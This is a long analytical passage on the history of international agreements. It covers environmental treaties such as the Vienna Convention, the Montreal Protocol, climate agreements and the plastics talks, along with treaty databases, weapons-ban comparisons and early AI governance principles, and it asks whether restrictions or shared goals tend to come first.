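Biermann and Kim count more than 1,300 environmental treaties in *Architectures of Earth System Governance*, so the ones diplomats usually cite are a small and unusually prominent sample. In some of the fields these treaties cover, governments began with a framework convention that contained no specific limits, and in others they put bans or limits in the first treaty.

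### How the framework-and-protocol method works

Governments that use this method usually go through five steps:

1. They agree on a general aim, such as protecting the ozone layer, and promise to take suitable measures towards it.
2. They set up shared monitoring and research, and report their own emissions in a common format.
3. They create a permanent body, usually called a conference of the parties, which meets regularly and has a secretariat and scientific advisers.
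4. When enough of them are ready, they negotiate a protocol with amounts and dates.
5. They tighten the limits as evidence and technology improve.

Koivurova and Pölönen explain in *Transboundary environmental impact assessment* that the framework method lets a treaty adapt to changing circumstances, whereas some older environmental treaties created no institutions to develop them further.

The method can build agreement because governments can start while the science is uncertain and the costs are unknown. Monitoring then gives them a common set of facts, and because they meet regularly, they don't need to convene a new conference whenever the facts change. Later agreements are also cheaper to run. In 1996, when governments were deciding how to add limits to the climate convention, UNFCCC officials suggested that a protocol could reuse the convention's secretariat, advisory bodies and reporting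 system.

Critics reply that a framework delays action, because a government earns credit by signing the convention and then has less reason to accept limits, and because the most reluctant states can slow the talks on a protocol from inside. Susskind, in *Environmental Diplomacy*, listed "fundamental flaws" in the method and argued that only a comprehensive approach to the global environment would work. On this view, states may comply fully with environmental treaties that require too little of them.

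The disagreement is largely about probabilities. Suppose negotiators who demand limits at once succeed with probability p, and failure means no limits for 20 years. If they start with a framework, they get limits after five years with probability r. Over 20 years, the first approach produces an average of 20p years of limits and the second 15r, so the framework is better if r exceeds 4p/3. If immediate limits have a 30 per cent chance, the framework needs more than a 40 per cent chance of producing them later. Defenders of starting with a framework think p is very low for most problems, while critics think signing the framework lowers r.

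The framework method puts vague commitments before precise ones, and either kind can concern a danger or a benefit. A framework convention therefore does not automatically contradict the ordering claim. Protecting the ozone layer, for example, is a vague aim, but its purpose is to prevent harm.

### Ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. When formal talks began in 1982, each side proposed the rule that would cost it least. The United States, Canada and several Nordic countries had already restricted CFC spray cans and wanted everyone to do the same. The European Community, whose factories had spare capacity, wanted to cap production capacity instead.

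Negotiators could not agree on a limit for CFCs, so the Vienna Convention of 22 March 1985 did not include one. It committed its members to take "appropriate measures", study the ozone layer and exchange data. Two months later, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley had fallen by more than a third. The discovery made the talks more urgent. Scientists still had not proved that CFCs were the cause when 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987.

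| Agreement | Limits on the main CFCs in rich countries |
|---|---|
| Vienna Convention, March 1985 | None |
| Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | Freeze at the 1986 level from mid-1989; cuts of 20% from mid-1993 and 50% from mid-1998 |
| London meeting, June 1990 | Cuts of 50% from 1995, 85% from 1997 and 100% from 2000 |
| Copenhagen meeting, November 1992 | Cuts of 75% from 1994 and 100% from 1996 |

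The limits apply to a country's production and to its consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. They cover a group of gases, each weighted by how much ozone it destroys. A country that used 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11, with a weight of 1, and 500 tonnes of CFC-113, with a weight of 0.8, started from 1,400 weighted tonnes. It could meet a 50 per cent cut with any combination that came to 700 weighted tonnes, such as 700 tonnes of CFC-11 and no CFC-113, so governments could protect the uses they valued most.

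A two-thirds vote of members can tighten the limit on a gas that the protocol already covers, provided that majorities of both rich and developing countries agree. In practice, members have reached these decisions by consensus. The new limit binds every member without further ratification. Adding a new gas requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

The protocol also restricted trade with non-members. From 1990 members could not import the controlled substances from them, and from 1993 they could not export to them. Members later stopped importing products such as refrigerators that contained CFCs. A non-member could avoid these bans by showing that it was complying with the protocol's limits.

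These measures made staying out more expensive as membership grew. Suppose a country saves 4 by staying out of the protocol but loses 0.1 in trade for each member. With 20 members it loses 2 and stays out, but with 60 it would lose 6, so it joins. The tipping point is 40 members, and each new member beyond that gives the remaining countries more reason to join.

Trade measures had less influence over China and India, which could make CFCs for their own large markets. Both countries used few CFCs in the 1980s but expected hundreds of millions of households to buy refrigerators. The 1987 text gave developing countries with low consumption ten extra years to comply and promised them help with substitutes, but it did not specify an amount. China and India stayed out and asked for money.

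In June 1990 governments agreed in London to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra costs of compliance, such as converting a refrigerator factory to another gas. Rich countries promised $160 million for the first three years, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the fund's executive committee, and the fund has since received more than $4 billion. As with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that had to give something up wanted a benefit in return, but here governments calculated what the benefit would cost and set a budget for it.

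By 2009 every UN member state had ratified the Montreal Protocol. Countries have since phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances it covers. In 2022 a UN scientific panel expected ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. Recovery is slow because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. Monitoring has also exposed a serious breach. In 2018 scientists reported that CFC-11 emissions were rising when production should have stopped. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

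Ozone is one of the strongest cases for the ordering claim. Governments agreed on a limit in 1987 and, three years later, on the money that brought in the largest poor countries. They agreed on the limit without a known threshold, the condition that made restraint stable in the laboratory experiments. But conditions were unusually favourable. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and could hope to sell the substitutes. American officials estimated that the limits would be worth far more to the United States than they cost, even if it acted alone, so it didn't face a prisoners' dilemma.

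### Air pollution

Governments had already used the method against acid rain. Scandinavian scientists had traced fish deaths in their lakes to sulphur from power stations in Britain and continental Europe. In November 1979 more than thirty countries on both sides of the Cold War signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution. The Soviet Union wanted an agreement with the West as part of détente, so the danger from sulphur was only one reason to sign. Britain and West Germany resisted limits, and members promised only to "endeavour to limit" pollution and reduce it as far as possible.

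The convention supported a monitoring network that had begun in 1977. The network's scientists calculated how much sulphur each country sent to every other, which made it harder for governments to deny their share of the pollution. West Germany dropped its opposition in 1982, after reports that pollution was killing its own forests. In July 1985, 21 states signed a protocol in Helsinki that required members to cut sulphur emissions, or the amount crossing their borders, by at least 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993.

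Members of the protocol together cut their emissions by more than half, but several had made most of their cuts before they signed, and others burned less coal for economic reasons. Britain refused to join and still cut its emissions by more than 30 per cent by 1993. The protocol therefore probably required little of many members beyond what they would have done anyway. Its successor in 1994 gave each country a different limit, based partly on how much acid the soils and lakes downwind could absorb. Governments could negotiate such limits only because the network had spent years measuring where the sulphur fell.

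### Climate

The climate convention of May 1992 followed the same design. Industrialised countries aimed to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but the United States would not accept a binding target. In 1995 the first conference of the parties decided that this aim was inadequate and began talks on stronger commitments.

The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 gave each industrialised country its own limit on greenhouse gas emissions. These averaged about 5 per cent below 1990 levels for the years 2008 to 2012, and developing countries had none. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 that July against any treaty on those terms, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Canada withdrew in 2011. The countries that stayed in met their limits, some by buying credits from others. Russia and Ukraine met theirs easily because their industries had shrunk after the Soviet collapse. World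 carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels still rose by about half between 1990 and 2012.

In the Paris Agreement of December 2015, governments agreed to hold global warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to keep it to 1.5°C. They gave up on negotiating limits for one another. Each must submit a national plan every five years and report on its progress, but it chooses what the plan contains. *Governance through Global Goals*, by Vijge, Biermann and colleagues, cites the lawyer Daniel Bodansky's judgement that the agreement's wording creates no clear individual obligations to achieve those plans.

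Almost every country joined, although the United States left for the second time in January 2026. Governments had moved from a vague common aim to binding limits for a minority of them, and then to a common numerical aim with no agreed limit for any of them. The critics' worry about delay applies strongly here. In November 2026, more than 34 years after adopting the convention, governments at the annual climate conference again failed to agree on fossil fuels, according to Ocean Conservancy's *A Gut Punch*.

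### Preventing "dangerous" interference: restriction or goal

Article 2 of the 1992 convention sets the objective of stabilising greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system". This could be called a restriction because it concerns a grave harm and implies a ceiling on the concentration of gases. Under the article, governments should also reach that level within a time frame that allows ecosystems to adapt, food production to continue and economies to develop sustainably.

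The objective in Article 2 can be called a goal because it describes a condition of the atmosphere that all states are to bring about together. It prohibits no particular act and assigns no state a share of the work, so a government could double its emissions without clearly breaking Article 2. Reaching the objective also means replacing much of the world's energy system, which involves at least as much building as abstaining.

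Under the rules for this test, Article 2 of the 1992 convention is neither a restriction nor an affirmative goal. Its purpose is to prevent grave harm, but it doesn't require any state to stop an activity or stay below a limit, so the first binding climate restriction is the Kyoto Protocol. The convention also committed rich countries to provide new money and technology to poorer ones. An affirmative goal came first if that help counts as a benefit in its own right, but a restriction came first if the help is seen as a way to pay for emission cuts.

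The word "dangerous" also helped governments agree. The convention didn't say how much warming was dangerous, so low-lying island states and oil exporters could both accept the term. In 2010 the parties adopted 2°C as a common limit, though scientists had not identified it as the point where catastrophe begins. As the threshold experiments would suggest, adopting the limit was not enough to get countries to make the emissions cuts it required.

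### Treaties that began with restrictions

Several environmental treaties did not have a framework stage.

The London Convention of December 1972 banned ships from dumping the most harmful materials at sea, including mercury compounds and high-level radioactive waste, and required permits for dumping other waste. In 1996 governments adopted a protocol that instead bans all dumping except for a short list of materials that states may permit, such as dredged mud and fish waste.

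The endangered species convention (CITES), which 21 countries signed in March 1973, also works through lists. It bars commercial trade in species threatened with extinction and requires export permits for others that trade could endanger. Members can move a species between lists by a two-thirds vote, as they did with the African elephant in 1989, when they banned the international ivory trade. A country can opt out of a change by filing a reservation.

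The history of the ship pollution convention (MARPOL) shows that the form of a restriction affects how well it can be enforced. In 1954 governments limited the oil that ships could discharge near coasts, but they could not watch tankers at night on the open sea. The 1973 convention and its 1978 protocol relied instead on standards for tankers' equipment, which inspectors could check in port. By 1978 too few states had ratified the 1973 convention for it to take effect. A series of tanker accidents in the winter of 1976–77 prompted governments to strengthen it through the protocol and bring both into force as one treaty.

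The Minamata Convention of October 2013 bans new mercury mines and gives existing ones 15 years to close. It also set a 2020 deadline for ending the manufacture of many products that contain mercury, such as thermometers and some batteries. It is much weaker on small-scale gold mining, the largest source of mercury pollution, where members must take steps to reduce mercury use and eliminate it "where feasible". Millions of poor miners depend on this work, and governments would struggle to enforce a ban.

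| Field | Opening treaty | First specific limit or ban | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean dumping | December 1972 | Same treaty | 0 |
| Endangered species | March 1973 | Same treaty | 0 |
| Ship pollution | May 1954 | Same treaty | 0 |
| Air pollution | November 1979 | July 1985 | 68 |
| Ozone | March 1985 | September 1987 | 30 |
| Climate | May 1992 | December 1997 | 67 |
| Mercury | October 2013 | Same treaty | 0 |

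The biodiversity convention of 1992 would have a gap of 92 months if its biosafety protocol counts as the first specific limit.

For the subjects without a gap, negotiators could list the banned materials, species or equipment, and officials could check most of them at a port, a border or a factory. Most of the bans also left alternatives open. By contrast, sulphur and carbon dioxide come from burning fuel, so a limit on either affects electricity prices and much of industry. Governments seem to have started with restrictions where they could name a narrow activity and give it up at modest cost, and with frameworks where they could not.

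This result is less clear if declarations count. At the UN conference in Stockholm in June 1972, governments adopted 26 broad principles on the environment, which covered economic development and aid as well as pollution. They also adopted recommendations that called for treaties on ocean dumping and the wildlife trade. Shared aims and general warnings therefore appeared at the same time, a few months before the first of these bans.

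### Governing by goals

Governments can also set a target and a date without writing rules. The political scientist Oran Young analysed the difference in a 2017 chapter of Kanie and Biermann's *Governing through Goals*. As Vijge and colleagues summarise it, rule-making sets out what specified actors must or must not do, for an indefinite period. Goal-setting establishes aims and targets for a fixed period and relies on enthusiastic support to get people to govern themselves. It can also help governments decide where to spend scarce resources. But Young thought officials may feel less urgency about a target without legal force.

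Young's distinction concerns the form of a commitment, while the ordering claim concerns its purpose, so all four combinations are possible.

| | To prevent harm | To bring about a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule** | The Montreal Protocol's limits on CFCs | The Chicago Convention's duty to open public airports to foreign aircraft on equal terms |
| **Goal with a date** | Halving the risk from pesticides by 2030 | Ending hunger by 2030 |

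The UN General Assembly adopted the largest set of such goals in September 2015. The 17 Sustainable Development Goals contain 169 targets, most with a 2030 deadline, on subjects from hunger to ocean life. *Global Governance by Goal-Setting* (Biermann, Kanie and Kim, 2017) identifies four features of this approach: an inclusive process, no legal force, weak institutions and wide freedom for each country.

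These features make agreement easier. Vijge and colleagues report that reducing inequality was contested in the negotiations, yet every government accepted a goal on it, including a hesitant United States. They think a binding goal would have made this impossible. They also cite Bodansky's argument that some political agreements, such as the Copenhagen climate accord of 2009, influenced states more than some treaties did. A non-binding target can be quite precise, and public reviews can embarrass a government that misses it.

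Members of the biodiversity convention took the same approach in December 2022. Their Kunming-Montreal framework has four goals for 2050 and 23 targets for 2030, including the pesticide target in the table and a target to conserve 30 per cent of the world's land and sea. The framework is a political decision by the members of a binding treaty, and each country decides how much to contribute. Their previous 20 targets expired in 2020, and the world had not fully met any of them.

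### What the Sustainable Development Goals changed

*The Sustainable Development Goals as a Transformative Force* proposes a suitable test: whether governments and others changed course because of the goals. In 2022, 61 scholars published an assessment of more than 3,000 studies on this question. They looked for changes in debate, laws and policies, and institutions, such as new ministries or committees.

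The researchers found that the goals had mainly changed how people talked. By then 176 countries had presented voluntary progress reports at the UN. Some governments had created offices to coordinate the work, and some cities had gone further than their national governments. But the researchers found little evidence that governments had moved substantial money towards the goals, and many governments pursued the ones that matched their existing plans. Paraguay's development plan for 2030 dated from 2014, a year before the goals existed. Four years after the goals were set, South Africa adopted an energy plan that still projected 59 per cent of electricity from coal in 2030.

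Many of the studies treated any progress towards the goals after 2015 as a result of the goals. That would exaggerate the goals' influence, so the team's finding of a small effect is more convincing. However, the assessment relied mainly on work in English, and few studies covered local governments or the poorest countries. It also ended in April 2021, less than six years into a 15-year programme.

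Later reviews mostly agree. *Research frontiers on the governance of the Sustainable Development Goals* (2024) describes uptake of the goals as patchy and often mainly symbolic. CORDIS's *Global Governance through Goals?*, the final report of a six-year European research project, found only limited effects. The project mapped relations among 276 international organisations and concluded that many cite the goals to justify what they were already doing.

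The most recent review is somewhat more favourable. In *Is goal-setting an effective strategy for global sustainability governance?*, Hickmann, Senit and Sun (2026) introduce seven studies and conclude that the goals have begun to become established in some national, local and private institutions, though this varies widely between places. They also accept that the world is not on track to meet the goals and describe a backlash in the United States and Argentina. An overlapping group of researchers produced much of this literature, so the reviews are not fully independent.

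This evidence supports the argument that states accept broad goals easily because such goals require little of them. It does not show that binding rules would have achieved more, because governments would probably have rejected a treaty with 169 legal duties. Every UN member has accepted both the Sustainable Development Goals and the Montreal Protocol, but the goals require far less of them.

### The plastics treaty talks

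In March 2022, governments at the UN Environment Assembly agreed to negotiate a binding treaty to end plastic pollution, covering the full life cycle of plastics. They aimed to finish by the end of 2024, but sessions in South Korea that year and in Geneva in August 2025 ended without an agreed text. In February 2026, delegates needed two rounds of secret voting just to choose a new chair, Julio Cordano of Chile, according to IISD, a Canadian think tank that reports on UN negotiations.

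The main dispute is over limits on plastic production. About 100 countries want the treaty to address its growth, and the European Union has said it cannot accept a treaty that deals only with waste. The United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit, though the United States supports provisions on waste management and reuse, according to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*. Manufacturers take a similar position. An industry group told Resource Recycling (2024) that the treaty should concentrate on "mismanaged waste", which it called the primary cause of the pollution.

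Both sides say they want to end the same harm, but this shared fear has not led them to agree on a restriction. Better waste collection has the widest support, and it is an affirmative goal that would bring a public service to places without one. This is the reverse of what the ordering claim predicts. Oil producers would lose sales under a cap but could keep selling if waste collection improved.

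Cordano's latest negotiating paper, from the end of November 2026, contains a clause that would exclude hydrocarbons and their derivatives from the treaty. Delegates could also use it to exclude either all production of primary plastics or only the amount that countries produce. The Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee (2024) had already considered excluding raw materials and basic polymers. Ocean Conservancy objects that the clause ignores the majority of countries. Cordano replied that everybody had to be able to accept the text. On 1 October, Cordano had said that a deal was possible in March, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026).

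A plastics treaty without production limits could still serve as a framework for adding them later if it kept production within its scope, as the Vienna Convention did when it postponed limits on CFCs. If the treaty excludes production, its members will have to change it before they can write a protocol on the subject. They may also lack the evidence for one. Packaging Insights' *New UN Global Plastics Treaty document omits accountability mechanisms, NGO warns* (2026) reports that the August version left out data on production and consumption. Without those data, the treaty would lack much of the kind of shared monitoring that made later limits on sulphur possible.

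The plastics treaty talks have worked by consensus, which let a few governments block production limits in Geneva, according to The Nation's *Global plastics pact stalls, petroleum producers reject plastic reduction*. The countries that want limits could adopt them on their own, as 21 states did for sulphur emissions in 1985. But producers elsewhere could then expand to supply the same buyers, unless the agreement also restricted trade with non-members, as the Montreal Protocol did. Formal negotiations resume in Nairobi in March 2027.

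## Comparisons across many treaties

The histories of nuclear technology, biotechnology, aviation and the environment draw on a few dozen famous agreements, which may not be typical of the more than 250,000 treaties that governments have concluded. Two research projects have coded larger sets of agreements, and other researchers have compared the effects of treaties and what became of weapons bans. All of these studies addressed other questions, so they provide only indirect evidence about the ordering claim.

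### The environmental agreements database

Ronald Mitchell, a political scientist at the University of Oregon, started the International Environmental Agreements (IEA) Database in 2002. Jean-Frédéric Morin now runs it at Université Laval in Quebec. The database catalogues the texts, memberships and design features of over 3,000 agreements (Mitchell, Andonova and colleagues, 2020, *What We Know (and Could Know) about International Environmental Agreements*). The IEA Database Project tries to list every agreement rather than a sample, but suspects it has missed more bilateral agreements than multilateral ones. The 2017 version held 1,275 multilateral agreements and 1,598 bilateral ones, according to the project's *IEA Database Version Release Notes*.

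The IEA Database Project's *Definitions* include a document only if governments intended it to be legally binding and one of its primary purposes is to prevent or manage human impacts on nature. This excludes declarations, resolutions and codes of conduct. The database therefore omits the Stockholm principles of 1972 and the Sustainable Development Goals, and researchers would need another source to compare treaties with non-binding texts. It includes treaties that never entered into force, but not negotiations in which governments signed nothing.

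For the 2020 article, Mitchell and colleagues assigned each agreement in the database to one of eight subjects, such as climate, species or pollution, using a program that searched titles for 235 keywords. The program classified any agreement with "ozone" in its title as pollution. The Vienna Convention, which set no limits on CFCs, is therefore in the same category as the Montreal Protocol, which limited them.

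Mitchell's *Coded Agreements* lists 172 texts that the project coded clause by clause. Of these, 157 provide for exchanging information, 132 contain measures to encourage compliance, and 63 provide money for the work itself. In a separate set of 211 agreements, 48 offer members technical or financial help. This figure comes closest to a count of affirmative goals, but it is a poor measure because such help may only support compliance with a restriction. Another variable records whether an agreement quantifies its "standards or goals", which combines the two kinds of commitment that a test would need to separate.

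The counts also depend heavily on definitions. About 31 per cent of the 211 agreements have enforcement provisions. The figure for another set of 266 is 13 per cent, but for that set researchers counted only specific mechanisms such as compliance committees and inspections.

The project's most useful feature for studying order is the lineage, its term for a chain of legally related agreements. One lineage includes the 1954 convention on oil pollution, its amendments, and MARPOL, which replaced the convention. A researcher could code the provisions in each lineage as risk restrictions or shared goals and see which kind came first.

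### A random sample of international law

In *The Continent of International Law*, Barbara Koremenos (2009), a political scientist at the University of Michigan, introduced a project that draws agreements at random from the United Nations Treaty Series. The finished sample has 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. Random selection keeps researchers from generalising from the few treaties they already know well.

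The University of Michigan's *The Continent of International Law* codes each agreement for which of twelve problems states were trying to solve. These include enforcement problems, in which states are tempted to cheat; distribution problems, in which they disagree over who gets what; and coordination problems. The categories correspond closely to the theories of Stein, Krasner and Fearon, so the data could help test why some agreements are easier than others. But the data don't separate restrictions from goals, because a weapons ban and a trade agreement may both involve a temptation to cheat.

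A random sample of agreements is also badly suited to studying which came first. If a sample includes one agreement in twenty, the chance that it includes both a field's first restriction and its first shared goal is 1/20 × 1/20, or one in 400, unless the same treaty contains both.

The sample also leaves out failed negotiations, as the Global Call's list of precedents does. In an appendix to her later book, also called *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos explains that findings from observed agreements generalize only if those agreements resemble a random subset for the question being studied. Signed agreements almost certainly don't resemble one when the question is which proposals are easiest to agree on.

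### Which treaties have measurable effects

A restriction is a weak precedent if states sign it early but then ignore it. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), by Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues, is a synthesis of 224 quantitative studies of whether treaties work. Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 of the studies reported enough detail to combine their results, and that the analysis covered 53 treaties.

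Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. The team found no significant intended effect, on average, for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Some results were the opposite of those intended. Studies associated the Convention on the Rights of the Child with more child labour and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade with less.

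Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that, outside trade and finance, the only design choice that seemed to help was enforcement through penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This is what the prisoners' dilemma predicts. But governments may accept penalties only in treaties they already intend to keep, in which case penalties would be more common in effective treaties without causing their success.

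The policy areas each mix restrictions with affirmative goals, so the result for trade doesn't show that goals work better. Security treaties can promise assistance, human rights treaties both prohibit torture and promise education, and trade treaties limit tariffs. The review also covered only treaties, so it can't show whether non-binding goals do worse.

One reason to doubt the broader verdict that most treaties fail is that states choose which treaties to join, so members and non-members may have differed beforehand. This problem had already divided researchers studying an International Monetary Fund rule on currency restrictions. Jana von Stein argued that the rule mostly screened for countries that were ready to comply. Simmons and Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can both screen its members and constrain them.

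Measurement can also hide progress. In *The Changing Standard of Accountability and the Positive Relationship between Human Rights* (2017), Christopher Fariss argued that monitors now hold governments to stricter standards than before, which makes countries that ratify human rights treaties look worse than they are. Other researchers dispute how much to correct for this.

Hoffman's team converted results to Z-statistics to compare studies of very different outcomes. A Z-statistic is an estimated effect divided by its standard error, which shrinks as the amount of data grows. If a study of 100 observations yields a Z of 1, a study that finds the same effect in 900 similar observations yields a Z of 3. Economists often have trade data for every pair of countries in every year, so trade treaties could score higher partly because there is more data on them.

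Treaties against rare disasters are especially hard to assess. Suppose a ban cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Over fifty years, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe rises from 61 to 78 per cent. That is a large benefit, but a statistical study would probably not detect it, because the most likely outcome is no catastrophe with or without the ban. The review is therefore better evidence against unenforced treaties on everyday conduct than against bans on catastrophic weapons.

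Hoffman and colleagues reduced another source of error by publishing their plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, in advance. The plan lists comparisons by policy area, enforcement and number of members, so the team did not choose these after seeing which gave striking results.

### Why some weapons bans held

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, compared past attempts to control weapons. Their summary has 44 entries, from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Some entries cover several treaties, and a few concern restraint without any formal agreement. Grouping their verdicts gives this tally:

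| Outcome | Entries |
|---|---|
| Successful, at least in part | 29 |
| Short-lived, or collapsed later | 6 |
| Failed | 6 |
| Unknown | 3 |

Scharre and Lamberth attribute the difference to desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on a weapon's military value compared with its "perceived horribleness", which covers needless suffering, harm to civilians and the danger of upsetting the political order. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can comply in practice and check on each other, and how many states have to take part. Military value matters most. States have been much more willing to give up poison gas than nuclear weapons, even though nuclear weapons cause far more suffering.

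They built on two earlier lists of factors. Sean Watts proposed six, including how new, widely deployed and notorious a weapon is. Rebecca Crootof proposed eight that affect outright bans, including whether a weapon can do something no other weapon can. Watts and Crootof agreed that effective weapons are the hardest to regulate.

The comparison also supports Schelling's argument for simple rules. Scharre and Lamberth classify three entries as regulating a weapon's use without banning it. Two failed, and the third, on incendiary weapons, had mixed success. They judge that all four bans on developing, producing, stockpiling and using a weapon were generally successful. Land mines are in both groups: the 1980 rules on how armies could use them failed, while the 1997 ban mostly held among its members. But the largest military powers never joined the ban, so its success is partly due to which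 countries signed.

Complicated rules have worked when only two states needed to agree and the rules applied in peacetime, as in the American and Soviet missile treaties. Bans on new weapons fare better when they prohibit a purpose, such as permanently blinding people with lasers, than when they depend on technical details. In 1899, for example, governments banned only gas delivered by projectiles, and Germany later released gas from canisters.

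Scharre and Lamberth also conclude that an agreement's legal status has had little or no effect on whether states complied with it. Germany broke binding rules on poison gas, while members of the Australia Group have largely followed non-binding ones. Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties had larger measured effects at signature than after ratification or entry into force, which is compatible with that conclusion. Both findings are reasons not to dismiss declarations when testing what governments agreed on first.

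The list has serious limits as evidence for the ordering claim. Every entry is a restriction, so there are no shared goals to compare them with. The list omits the failed disarmament talks of 1932–34 and the atomic energy talks of 1946, which makes restrictions look easier than they were. Twelve entries aimed only to prevent unnecessary suffering, and most of those, like the ban on blinding lasers, did not concern a grave risk. The verdicts are also sometimes generous, as when the Biological Weapons Convention is counted as generally successful despite the secret Soviet programme.

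Scharre and Lamberth have not tested their factors on cases beyond those they drew them from. A reader who already knows that a ban held can easily decide that the weapon was horrible or not very useful. Scharre and Lamberth admit that it is hard to say why being blinded by a laser is worse for a soldier than being killed.

### The four fields side by side

No dataset compares goals with restrictions, but the four histories allow a rough comparison. The table lists the earliest clear example of each kind. The treaty columns use ozone to represent the environment because that field covers too many subjects to have a meaningful first treaty.

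| Field | First non-binding goal | First binding goal | First non-binding restriction | First binding restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Moscow communiqué, 1945 | IAEA Statute, 1956 | Moscow communiqué, 1945 | IAEA Statute, 1956, for states receiving aid |
| Biology | Smallpox eradication, 1959 | Sanitary convention, 1892 | UN call to observe the Geneva Protocol, 1966 | Sanitary convention, 1892 |
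| Aviation | No clear example | Paris Convention, 1919 | None adopted; draft rules, 1923 | Ban on bombing from balloons, 1899 |
| Environment | Stockholm principles, 1972 | Montreal Protocol's promise of help, 1987 | Stockholm principles, 1972 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |

The order changes with the agreements that count:

| What counts | Restriction first | Tie | Goal first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agreements | Aviation | Nuclear, biology, environment | None |
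| Non-binding agreements only | None | Nuclear, environment | Biology |
| Binding agreements only | Aviation | Nuclear, biology, environment | None |
| Binding agreements mainly about a catastrophe | Nuclear, aviation | Biology, environment | None |

Restrictions come first more often among treaties than among declarations, which fits the argument that vague goals are easy to sign. They come first even more often when the comparison includes only agreements about catastrophes, because that rule excludes the IAEA Statute and makes the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 the first nuclear agreement. But the rule comes close to assuming its conclusion, because most affirmative goals appear in agreements about using a technology, and excluding those agreements removes most of the goals that could have come first.

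Two further choices would put restrictions first in all four fields. If disease control does not count as biotechnology, that field begins with the Geneva Protocol of 1925. If the promise of help in the Montreal Protocol was too vague to count, the first binding goal for ozone came with the fund that governments created in 1990. Ignoring the IAEA Statute's conditions on aid, or starting the history of aviation with civil flight, would instead favour goals.

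Even if restrictions came first in all four fields, that would prove little. It would happen by chance about 6 per cent of the time if each order were equally likely. The fields also influenced each other. Diplomats reused wording from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the Biological Weapons Convention, so the two treaties are not independent evidence of what states prefer.

### A study that could test the claim

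Mitchell's and Koremenos's data, the synthesis by Hoffman and colleagues, and Scharre and Lamberth's list do not test whether risk restrictions or shared goals come first. A proper test would start with a list of technologies rather than treaties. Researchers would draw the list from general histories of science and industry before checking which technologies governments had regulated, so that it included fields where governments reached no agreement.

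A study that counts which kind of agreement came first in each field would need a large sample. If restrictions came first in 70 per cent of fields, it would need about 40 fields with a clear order to have a good chance of distinguishing that from an even split. If three-quarters of fields were ties, as they are when all agreements are included, it would need about 160 fields in total, and there may not be that many suitable technologies.

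The proposal is a better unit of comparison. For each technology, researchers would collect every formal proposal that governments made, including those that failed, and record how long each was under negotiation and whether it was adopted. This approach, called survival analysis, uses data from unfinished cases too. Suppose one restriction is adopted after 4 years and another is still under discussion after 20, while two goals are each adopted after 8 years. The restrictions produced one agreement in 24 total years of negotiation and the goals produced two in 16, so the goals were adopted at three times the yearly rate. Comparing only the adopted proposals would leave out the unfinished restriction and make restrictions look twice as fast as goals.

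Two people who did not know the hypothesis would code each provision by the rules used in the case histories, and the study would report how often they disagreed. They would also record which major powers supported each proposal and estimate its depth. Mitchell's lineages could supply much of the environmental sample, but researchers would have to add declarations and failed talks from conference records.

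The main comparison group would be goals proposed in the same field at about the same time that were similarly precise and burdensome for governments. Otherwise, a study might compare a detailed ban with a vague promise and mistake the effect of vagueness for the effect of purpose. A second group would be technologies that posed no grave risk, such as the telegraph. If the ordering claim is right, restrictions should succeed faster than matched goals where the danger is grave, and their advantage should be smaller or absent elsewhere. If the advantage disappeared when restrictions and goals required equally large changes from governments, the better explanation would be that governments agree first on whatever burdens them least.

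Such a study would test whether the claim is historically accurate. It would be harder to test whether the claim is good advice, because negotiators don't choose their opening subject at random. They may start with a restriction because agreement on it already looks likely, and its success would then be weak evidence of what would have happened if they had started with a goal.

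## Artificial intelligence: broad aims and narrow restrictions

Since 2019, large groups of governments have endorsed broad statements about developing AI for everyone's benefit. Military powers have separately discussed specific restrictions, and the few that the United States and China both accept date from 2024 or later. Nearly all of these texts are non-binding, so AI is mainly a test of whether the ordering claim holds for declarations.

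### Principles for everyone

In May 2019 the members of the OECD and six other countries adopted five principles for AI and five recommendations to governments. The principles cover inclusive growth, human rights and fairness, transparency, safety, and accountability. The recommendations include funding research, training workers and cooperating across borders. A month later the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and Russia, adopted principles taken from the OECD's.

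The history starts with the G20 text under the rule for choosing a starting date, because it was the first general statement on AI that all the main rivals supported. The text counts as an affirmative goal because it doesn't bar governments from doing anything, although one of its principles is that AI systems should be robust, secure and safe. The OECD still works mainly on shared standards. In a submission to the UN's 2026 talks on AI, OECD officials supported making national approaches to AI governance compatible (OECD 2026).

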